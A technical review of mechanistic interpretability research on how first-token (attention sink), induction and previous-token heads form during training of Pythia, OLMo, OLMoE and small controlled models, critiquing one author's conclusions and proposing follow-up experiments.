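A threshold can also turn slow growth into a jump. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* derives how attention to BOS grows in a simplified one-layer model of the Bigram-Backcopy task. If the value vector at BOS is small, the score of BOS rises roughly as

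$$\alpha(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln t,$$

where $t$ is training time and the other tokens' scores stay at zero. The attention to BOS divided by the attention to everything else then grows in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, and so would a selectivity ratio with a measured baseline. From 117 to 264 billion tokens, $\sqrt{t}$ grows by a factor of 1.5, enough to take a head from a ratio of 20 to 30. If many of OLMo's heads were just below the threshold at 117 billion tokens, they could all have crossed it without any sudden change.

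This is a rough guide at best, since the derivation holds most of the model fixed. In a one-layer transformer trained normally on the same task, the score grew about logarithmically between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, then sped up before levelling off near 100,000. Plotting the ratios of all of OLMo's heads at each checkpoint would show whether they rose together or jumped.

Abrupt rises also occur in heads other than first-token heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) tracked retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, across 45 checkpoints of OLMo 2, a later model. Their number stayed near 100 for the first 2,014 billion tokens and then rose about 3.5-fold. The researchers decline to call this a formal phase transition, because it comes from a single run and may depend on that run's optimizer, data mixture or learning-rate schedule. The same caution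 applies to OLMo 1B.

### Which heads come first

Xu recorded the first checkpoint at which each model reached certain milestones:

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three induction heads | 6B | 23B | 20B |
| 30 previous-token heads | 6B | 117B | 20B |
| 10% of heads are first-token | 6B | 264B | 41B |
| 50% of heads are first-token | 300B | 264B | 419B |

From the first and last rows, Xu concludes that induction heads and first-token heads form in two separate transitions, separated by a factor of 10 to 20 in training tokens in OLMo and OLMoE. But this compares the point when a model has three induction heads with the point when it has 128 first-token heads. OLMoE already had nine first-token heads at its first checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so with a threshold of three for both kinds, both had formed by then. Only OLMo clearly had induction heads first,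 since its tables show no first-token heads until 117 billion tokens.

In Pythia, previous-token and first-token heads both appeared between the checkpoints at 1.1 and 6 billion tokens. In a separate measurement at 2.1 billion tokens, Xu found an induction ratio of 125, well above the threshold of 50 for induction heads. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that attention sinks emerged at about the same point in Pythia 410M and 6.9B. If the same is true of Pythia 1B, the two kinds of head began to form at nearly the same time.

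Attention to the first token then takes much longer to reach its final strength. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, measured how far differences between positions can temporarily grow when a head's attention pattern is applied repeatedly. First-token heads suppress this growth compared with randomly rearranged versions of their own attention weights. Across 13 checkpoints of Pythia 410M, the suppression in the typical head was absent at 1.1 billion tokens, reached 14% of its final strength at 2.1 billion, passed half at 8.4 billion, and kept strengthening until training ended at 300 billion.

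The milestone for previous-token heads is hard to interpret. It requires 30 heads with a ratio of at least 30, which is almost a quarter of Pythia's heads but only an eighth of OLMo's. OLMo reached it at 117 billion tokens, long after it had three induction heads. An induction head normally needs a previous-token head to supply its keys, but a few previous-token heads are enough. Xu also reports that in every model, the strongest previous-token head passed a ratio of 100 within the first 2.1% of training, which for OLMo was no later than the checkpoint at 52 billion tokens.

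The FineWeb model from Xu's survey gives a more detailed timeline, with 89 checkpoints over 17,600 steps. For each of the 30 top-ranked heads, Xu recorded when the outputs began to vary widely from text to text, defined as the point where their participation ratio first exceeded 15. The five induction heads reached this threshold between steps 800 and 1,000. The first of the nine previous-token heads reached it just as early, but the last took until step 4,600. Previous-token heads therefore seem to form over a longer period, some early enough for the induction heads to use and others later.

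### From induction head to first-token head

Once a head became a first-token head, it stayed one in all three models, at every threshold Xu used. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* describes a feedback loop in training that could explain this. When the value vector at the first position is small, training raises the attention scores for that position. As more attention goes there, the value vector affects more predictions, so training shrinks it further.

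Induction heads were less permanent. Xu compared the first and final sets of induction heads in each model and found that only about a third of the heads in either set were in both. In OLMoE, the ratios of the two strongest early induction heads, L7H15 and L6H1, fell from above 150 to 3 and 1. They were replaced by new ones such as L9H8, whose ratio rose from 25 to 165.

To find out whether the early induction heads still mattered, Xu ablated them and measured how often the model predicted B after the second A. The last column compares the effect at the end of training with removals of random heads from the same layers, in standard deviations:

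| Heads removed | What they became | Change in accuracy when they formed | Change at the end | Compared with random removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, three early induction heads | first-token | −10.2 points | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia, final induction heads | still induction | – | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE, L10H2 | first-token | – | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE, L6H1 | duplicate-token | – | −3.1 | −5.5 |
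| OLMoE, L3H15 | duplicate-token throughout | – | −3.2 | −5.6 |

Heads that turned into first-token heads no longer had a clear effect on the task, but L6H1, which turned into a duplicate-token head, still did. Xu suggests that finding the earlier copy of a token is one step of induction, so L6H1 only changed its role within the circuit. L3H15 supports this, because removing it harms the task even though it was never an induction head. The basic two-layer circuit works without a duplicate-token head, so OLMoE may use an additional route.

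The conversion was often incomplete. The three Pythia heads ended with first-token ratios of 83 to 184, which means roughly 25% to 42% of their attention went to the first token if the baseline is measured. For L10H2, the final share was about 70%. The induction score of L5H7, one of Pythia's strongest early induction heads, fell only to about 50, the threshold for an induction head.

Some of these heads may also still perform induction on other text. Li found that on ordinary text, induction heads in GPT-2 small can look like pure first-token heads, with 79% to 97% of their attention on BOS. When a random sequence repeats, they put 84% to 93% of their attention on the matching position in the second copy. Xu's test contains a repeat, so a working induction head should respond to it. But only one token matches, and the scrubbing experiments suggested that induction heads can also depend on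 longer matches. A head that now needs two or three matching tokens would appear to have stopped working. Repeating the ablation on longer repeated passages would test this.

The function was less stable than Xu suggests. When the three early Pythia heads formed, removing them lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, so the model's accuracy must have been at least 10.2% then. The finished model scored only 4.05%. OLMoE's accuracy fell similarly, from at least 10.3% to 4.80%. The new induction heads did not keep accuracy at its earlier level, at least on random text.

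### Can layers 0 and 1 hold first-token heads?

Xu found no first-token heads in layers 0 and 1 at any checkpoint and concluded that this is an architectural property that training cannot change. Studies of other models contradict that conclusion. Peng and colleagues found that, with BOS in place, practically every head in layer 1 of Llama 3.2 3B is a sink, as are most heads in layer 0.

The test text probably explains the difference. Xu's random sequences apparently have no BOS token, and without one the Llama models had no sinks in their first two layers either. Xu's result may therefore hold when position 0 is an ordinary token, without ruling out first-token heads in those layers.

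The one-layer Bigram-Backcopy model and the apostrophe head in layer 0 of Gemma 7B also show that the architecture allows them.

Xu's explanation is that the input to layers 0 and 1 does not yet combine information from several tokens, so a sink would serve no purpose there. Xu infers this about the input to layer 1 from the absence of first-token heads in layer 0. But previous-token heads also combine information from different tokens, and Xu found strong ones in layer 0 of OLMo and OLMoE, so layer 1 of these models receives information from more than one token.

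The boundary also varies between models. Pythia 1B has no first-token heads in layers 2 and 3 either, so only the first two layers lack them in all three models. The layer that produces massive activations at position 0 might explain the boundary better. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* finds that the massive activations and the sinks begin at a layer that is fixed for each finished model, whatever the prompt. The lowest layer with first-token heads went from 3 to 2 in OLMo and from 7 to 2 in OLMoE during training, so the layer where massive activations begin may also move. Measuring them at the same checkpoints would show whether they moved before the heads did.

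### What the models were trained on

Xu uses the three models to make two controlled comparisons. Pythia and OLMo are supposed to differ in their training data (the Pile and DCLM, respectively), and OLMo and OLMoE in whether they use a mixture of experts. The second comparison requires OLMo and OLMoE to share a corpus, and Xu says both were trained on DCLM.

According to Ai2's model card, however, OLMo 1B was trained on Dolma 1.7, a different collection. Ai2's repository for OLMoE, *OLMoE-1B-7B-0924*, lists a data set called OLMoE-mix-0924. A release post, *OLMoE and the hidden simplicity in training better foundation models*, says the training data is largely DCLM. An online summary of the OLMoE paper, *OLMoE OpenMixture of ExpertsLanguageModels*, also lists code, scientific papers, mathematics and Wikipedia. It reports that the developers got better results with their mix than with Dolma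 1.7, so they regarded the two as different data.

Xu's argument that the same data produced a sharp rise in OLMo and a gradual one in OLMoE therefore fails. Besides the experts, the same summary lists other architectural differences: a different normalisation of the residual stream and an additional normalisation of queries and keys, which directly affects attention scores. Either could change how quickly first-token heads form. Xu also puts the difference between the two final shares at about 10 percentage points, but it is 5.1.

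Pythia and OLMo were trained on different corpora, the Pile and Dolma, and they also differ in architecture, number of heads and length of training. Pythia's training stopped after 300 billion tokens, when its share of first-token heads was still rising, while OLMo's continued to ten times as many. Xu attributes higher final shares to DCLM, but at 419 billion tokens, 50.8% of heads in OLMoE, the one model trained mostly on DCLM, were first-token heads, a smaller share than Pythia had at 300 billion. OLMoE overtook Pythia's final share only with further training.

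Learning rate could also matter. In a small model, Gu and colleagues found a sink rate of 18.18% with a learning rate of 0.0004, but only 2.90% with 0.0001 after the same number of steps. Training for four times as many steps at the lower learning rate raised the sink rate to 6.29%, even though this model then predicted slightly better than the one trained at 0.0004. Xu does not control for learning rate, which peaks at 0.0004 for OLMo 1B.

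Each model also comes from a single training run, as Xu acknowledges, so another seed might change the timing or the shape of a curve. Corpus, architecture and training length vary together across the models, so more runs of each model would not separate their effects. To isolate the effect of data, researchers would have to train the same architecture on different corpora for the same number of tokens, with the same learning-rate schedule and several seeds for each corpus.

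## Controlled training runs: what the data changes

In a model with 60 million parameters, starting every training text with the same token raised the share of first-token heads from 18% to 74%. This and similar experiments show that training data can change how many first-token heads form and which position they attend to. None of the experiments compared the same model trained from scratch on two different corpora, so they don't show how much the choice of corpus matters. There is less evidence on previous-token heads, because studies that vary the data have mostly measured induction heads.

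### The first few tokens

Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-type models, with 10 layers of 8 heads, on 5 billion tokens from the Pile. They cut the data into texts of 2,048 tokens and trained for 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each, so a model went through its data roughly four times. They measured the sink rate at the 0.3 threshold, on 100 texts of 64 tokens without BOS. The standard model reached 18.18%. For the other models in this table, they replaced one or two tokens in every training text:

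| Change to the training texts | Sink rate at position 0 | At position 1 | At position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18% | – | – |
| Random token at position 0 | 27.03% | – | – |
| Random token at position 1 | 20.99% | – | – |
| Random tokens at positions 0 and 1 | 1.98% | 14.08% | – |
| Same token always at position 0 | 74.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Same token always at position 1 | 0.00% | 69.03% | 0.00% |
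| Same token always at position 2 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 69.64% |

A random first token produced more sinks than an ordinary one, even though it carries no information about the rest of the text. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that line breaks could replace Llama 2's first four tokens. Using the same token every time had a much larger effect, and when that token was placed at position 1 or 2, the sink moved with it.

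Barbero and colleagues argue that a sink only needs to be at the start of the text, where it can keep all later tokens from mixing. Position 2 works almost as well, since only two tokens come before it. But if being at the start were all that mattered, the sink should not have moved completely away from position 0. The sink seems to form at a position that heads can easily identify.

Part of the table fits Peng and colleagues' explanation that a stable sink forms more easily where the best prediction is always the same. If the token at position 0 is random, it is unrelated to what follows, so the best prediction there is the same for every text. If only the token at position 1 is random, the best prediction at position 0 is again always the same, because the next token is unpredictable. In both cases the sink stayed at position 0 and became somewhat stronger. With both tokens random, the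 best prediction is constant at both positions, so the sink could form at either, and the explanation doesn't account for why it formed at position 1.

The fixed tokens need a different explanation. When the same token was always at position 1, position 0 had a sink rate of 0.00%, even though always having to predict the same token from there should make it a good sink. A token with the same input vector in every text is evidently easier to use as a sink than a position from which the model always predicts the same token.

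Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The sink rate varied between 16.19% and 18.18%, with no clear trend, when the batch size changed from 0.25 to 2 million tokens, so the rise to 20.99% is hard to interpret. The effects of the fixed tokens are far too large to come from this kind of variation.

### The amount of data and the training settings

Gu and colleagues also reduced the training data from 5 billion tokens to as little as 50 million, while keeping the batch size and number of steps the same. With 50 or 100 million tokens, the sink rate stayed below 1% throughout training.

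These models went through their data hundreds of times and overfitted, memorising the training texts and getting worse at predicting new ones. Gu and colleagues conclude that the sink depends on the amount of data and not on overfitting. This is hard to establish because overfitting began between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when the sink first appears in the standard model, so a sink had little time to form before the models began to memorise. Training on the same small data set with stronger protection against overfitting would be a better test.

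The learning rate can have as large an effect as these changes to the data. In the following runs, each halving of the learning rate came with twice as many steps:

| Learning rate | Steps | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.44% | 3.79 |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.81% | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.29% | 3.67 |

The sink rate fell as the models got better at predicting text, so a higher sink rate is not simply a sign of better training. With 20,000 steps instead of 10,000, the highest learning rate gave a sink rate of 32.23%.

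Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, also strongly affects the sink rate. The rate was about 15% without weight decay, 18.18% at the standard setting of 0.1 and 41.08% at 0.5. At 5.0 the sink was gone, but the model hardly worked, with a loss of 5.24. The sink rate was also higher with learned position embeddings (33.13%) than with rotary encoding (18.18%).

Models from different developers usually differ in several of these settings, so a difference in their sink rates is weak evidence about their training data unless the settings match. The kind of text used for testing matters less. Gu and colleagues found that each of four finished models had similar sink rates across the Pile's 17 domains, from computer code to medical abstracts. An individual head can still act as a sink in some domains and not others, as one did in Llama 2 7B, without changing the model's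 overall rate much.

### Text length, packing and BOS

The models that Barbero and colleagues trained on 128-token texts formed almost no attention sinks, and those trained on longer texts formed more. Each model was trained on 5 billion tokens, which is enough for about 39 million texts of 128 tokens but only 2.4 million of 2,048. The models with the shortest texts were therefore trained on the first position sixteen times as often as those with 2,048-token texts, so too little training on that position can't explain why they formed so few sinks.

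Documents rarely have exactly the right length for training, so developers pack them by joining them end to end, with a marker at each boundary, and cutting the result into texts of equal length. Many training texts therefore begin in the middle of a document. Some developers add intra-document masking, which stops a token from attending to other documents in the same text.

Barbero and colleagues varied both the masking and the use of BOS in models of about 120 million parameters. Each trained on 30 billion tokens, in texts of 2,048. They then tested the models on 100 texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, with and without BOS:

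| Masking between documents | BOS in training | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | none | 65.10% | 65.15% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| No | always at position 0 | 90.84% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| Yes | none | – | 28.23% | – | 2.67 |
| Yes | before every document | 83.33% | 50.24% | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Yes | always at position 0 | 90.56% | 0.00% | 2.67 | 7.78 |

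The model in the first row never had a separate BOS token, so the researchers put its end-of-document marker at the front instead. This made no difference. A marker that appears at arbitrary places in the training texts apparently gets no special role as a sink.

When every training text starts with a BOS token, the model has a higher sink rate but depends completely on the token, because training never required it to find the start of a text any other way. For the model trained with BOS before every document, some training texts began in the middle of a document, so it also had to learn to work without the token. Removing BOS lowered this model's sink rate from 83% to 50% and barely changed its loss.

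This may explain why Llama 3.1 8B keeps most of its first-token heads without BOS. Peng and colleagues assumed that Llama always saw BOS at position 0 in training, but the models trained that way in these experiments lost the sink when BOS was missing. Llama's behaviour would make more sense if its training texts occasionally started without BOS, which would also fit Xiao and colleagues' account of Llama 2's training. But the models here are much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B and were trained on far fewer tokens, so they might depend more on BOS.

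Without a BOS token, masking reduced the sink rate from 65% to 28%. Masking leaves most tokens with less text to attend to, so the drop fits the result for shorter training texts.

The advantage of having BOS at position 0 may not last. In Peng and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models, it had disappeared after 100 billion tokens. The models in the table stopped at 30 billion tokens, so the gap between 65% and 91% might also have closed with more training.

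### Repeated word pairs and induction heads

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the training data more systematically, but measured only induction, not attention to the previous token. Their test text was a random sequence followed by a copy of itself. For each model, they recorded how strongly the best head attended to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current token.

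Most of their models were GPT-2 types with two layers and 50 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the number of texts per batch, $B$, and the number of tokens per text, $C$. Together with larger GPT-2 models and six Pythia models, these runs gave a simple formula for the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

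Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Doubling the length of the texts cuts the number of steps needed by about 35%, but each step processes twice as many tokens, so the total tokens needed rise by about 30%. For Pythia, with 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per batch, the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. This fits Xu's measurement of a strong induction head in Pythia 1B at 2.1 billion tokens.

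With texts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. Short texts contain few repeated pairs of neighbouring tokens, so Aoyama and colleagues tested the effect of repetition separately. They kept the length at 64 tokens and changed the share of texts in which at least one such pair occurred twice. More repetition made induction heads stronger but did not make them start forming significantly earlier. When only 30% of the texts contained a repeated pair, none formed.

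A further experiment separated two aspects of repetition:

- **Frequency** is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the text.
- **Reliability** is how often such a token has the same successor as before.

In "the cat saw the dog and the cat slept", three of the nine words repeat an earlier word ("the" twice and "cat" once), so the frequency is 3/9. Of those three, only the last "the" is followed by a word that also followed an earlier "the" ("cat"), so the reliability is 1/3.

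Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial texts from the word-pair statistics of real English and trained 60 models with different combinations of the two. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

Induction heads form only if enough repeated tokens are followed by the same token as before. The share required (the reliability) depends on how many tokens are repeats (the frequency). It is about 20% if half of all tokens are repeats, and 89% if only one in a hundred is. Reliability affected the strength of the induction heads more than twice as much as frequency did, and at 10% reliability none formed at any frequency.

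In a third set of experiments, which used fully artificial data, repetition alone was not enough to produce induction heads. When each token was independent of the one before it, the models formed no induction heads, according to the main measure, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%. Other measures showed some induction-like behaviour in these models.

In a two-layer model, an induction head normally needs a previous-token head in layer 0, so the successful runs probably contain at least one. It is harder to tell whether the unsuccessful runs do. Two preceding words usually predict the next word better than one, so a previous-token head could be useful even in an eight-token text with no repetition. The artificial texts offer no such benefit, because apart from the added repetition, each token depends only on the one before it. Measuring previous-token attention in both kinds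 of model would show whether these heads form mainly for induction or for short-range prediction. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints per model, so this would not require new training.

The two kinds of head also seem to respond differently to the length of the training texts. Induction heads formed in models trained on 64-token texts, so some previous-token heads presumably did too, but Barbero and colleagues found almost no first-token heads in models trained on 128-token texts. The models differ in design and training, so confirming this would require counting both kinds of head in the same runs.

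### A task that requires the previous token

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, came closer to measuring previous-token heads. Their models learned associative recall, in which the model sees pairs of a key and a value, then one of the keys again, and has to supply the matching value. The researchers tracked attention from each relevant value to its key, which is attention to the previous token if the value comes directly after the key.

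This previous-token attention increased as the model learned the task, as did attention from the final key to the correct value. The first occurred only in layer 3 and the second only in layer 4 (in the paper's numbering), and all heads within a layer behaved similarly. So even in a simple task, the previous-token step does not have to happen in the lowest layers.

In other runs, repetition in the training data made the model learn the task sooner. But the attention measurements come from an experiment without repetition, in which the previous-token step developed together with the ability to do the task. Repetition probably speeds up both, since the task requires this step, but the experiment did not test that directly.

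Longer inputs delayed learning in associative recall, but in ordinary text they made induction heads form in fewer steps. Aoyama and colleagues think that longer inputs provide more tokens per step and, in ordinary text, more repeated pairs, but also more competing tokens among which the model has to find the right one. This last effect is easier to see in associative recall.

### From FineWeb to OpenWebText

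The FineWeb model in Xu's survey, which has 124 million parameters, trained on FineWeb for 17,600 steps and then switched to OpenWebText, another collection of English web pages. After 8,000 steps on OpenWebText, 20.1% of its heads were first-token heads, the same share as before the switch. The same five heads (L7H4, L8H5, L8H6, L8H8 and L8H10) passed the threshold for induction heads before and after the switch, and no others did.

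Xu concludes that the formation of first-token heads does not depend on which of the two corpora the model trains on. But the heads had already formed before the switch, so the result shows only that existing heads persist after a change to similar text. We would expect their share not to fall even if the second corpus would have produced fewer from scratch, because in Xu's later study of Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, no first-token head ever stopped being one. Xu does not report how many previous-token heads the model had before and after the switch.

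The survey states that the two corpora are similar and that the continuation was short, at about 0.5 billion tokens. But if the first 17,600 steps covered roughly 10 billion tokens, as the data set's name (FineWeb-10B) suggests, the continuation's 8,000 steps would cover about 4.5 billion at the same batch size. Either the batches became much smaller or one of the numbers is wrong. A switch to computer code or another language would be a harder test, especially early in training, before most first-token heads have formed.

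### Does the Pile explain Pythia's first-token heads?

The FineWeb model has far fewer first-token heads than Pythia 410M, where they make up at least 70% of all heads. Xu briefly suggests that the use of BOS tokens in the Pile might be the reason.

Whoever trains a model decides whether to add a BOS token. Pythia's input does not start with one, and Xu gives no evidence that it did during training. The tokenised training data would show whether Pythia's training texts contained BOS tokens or only markers between documents.

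Barbero and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on Xu's suggestion. If Pythia had always seen BOS at position 0 in training, its first-token heads should largely disappear without it, yet Xu found them in random text that apparently had no BOS. If the training texts only had markers between documents, these probably had little effect, as in the model whose sink rate was the same with and without a marker at the front. Xu's suggestion could still be right if Pythia was trained with both intra-document masking and a BOS token before every document. With that masking, adding the BOS token raised the sink rate from 28% to 50%, even on test texts without BOS.

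The two models also differ in many other ways:

| | FineWeb model | Pythia 410M | Model likely to have more first-token heads as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | web pages | many kinds of text | unknown |
| Training tokens | about 10 billion | 300 billion | Pythia |
| Length of training texts | probably 1,024 | 2,048 | Pythia |
| Layers and heads per layer | 12 and 12 | 24 and 16 | Pythia |
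| Position encoding | learned | rotary | FineWeb model |
| Learning rate and weight decay | not matched | not matched | unknown |

The FineWeb model may have fewer first-token heads mainly because its training stopped much earlier. By Xu's measure, first-token heads made up 10.9% of the heads in Pythia 1B after 6 billion tokens and 29.7% after 21 billion. Interpolating between these on a logarithmic scale gives about 19% at 10 billion, close to the FineWeb model's 20.1%. The match could be partly luck, since Pythia 1B is larger and has a different architecture.

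Counting first-token heads in a Pythia 160M checkpoint from near 10 billion tokens would test this with little compute. Pythia 160M has the same number of layers and heads as the FineWeb model, and checkpoints from throughout its training are public. This comparison would remove most of the differences in size and training length. If the share were still far above 20%, the corpus, the position encoding and the training settings would remain as possible explanations.

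Researchers would have to train new models to separate the effect of BOS from that of the corpus. One design would train models with the Pythia 160M architecture on the Pile and on FineWeb. On each corpus, some models would train without any special token, some with a marker between documents, and some with BOS always at position 0. All would use the same tokenizer, text length, learning-rate schedule and number of tokens. Three seeds per combination would make 18 runs. Barbero and colleagues needed up to 24 hours on one H100 processor to train a 120-million-parameter model on 5 billion tokens. At that speed, 18 runs of 30 billion tokens each would take about 108 processor-days, or somewhat more because Pythia 160M is larger.

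The researchers would test every checkpoint with and without BOS. If the corpus matters, models trained on the Pile and on FineWeb should differ even when they treat BOS the same way. If BOS is responsible, results within each corpus should differ with and without it. The researchers could also use these checkpoints to track how each head's attention to the previous token develops, which would provide the missing comparison for previous-token heads.
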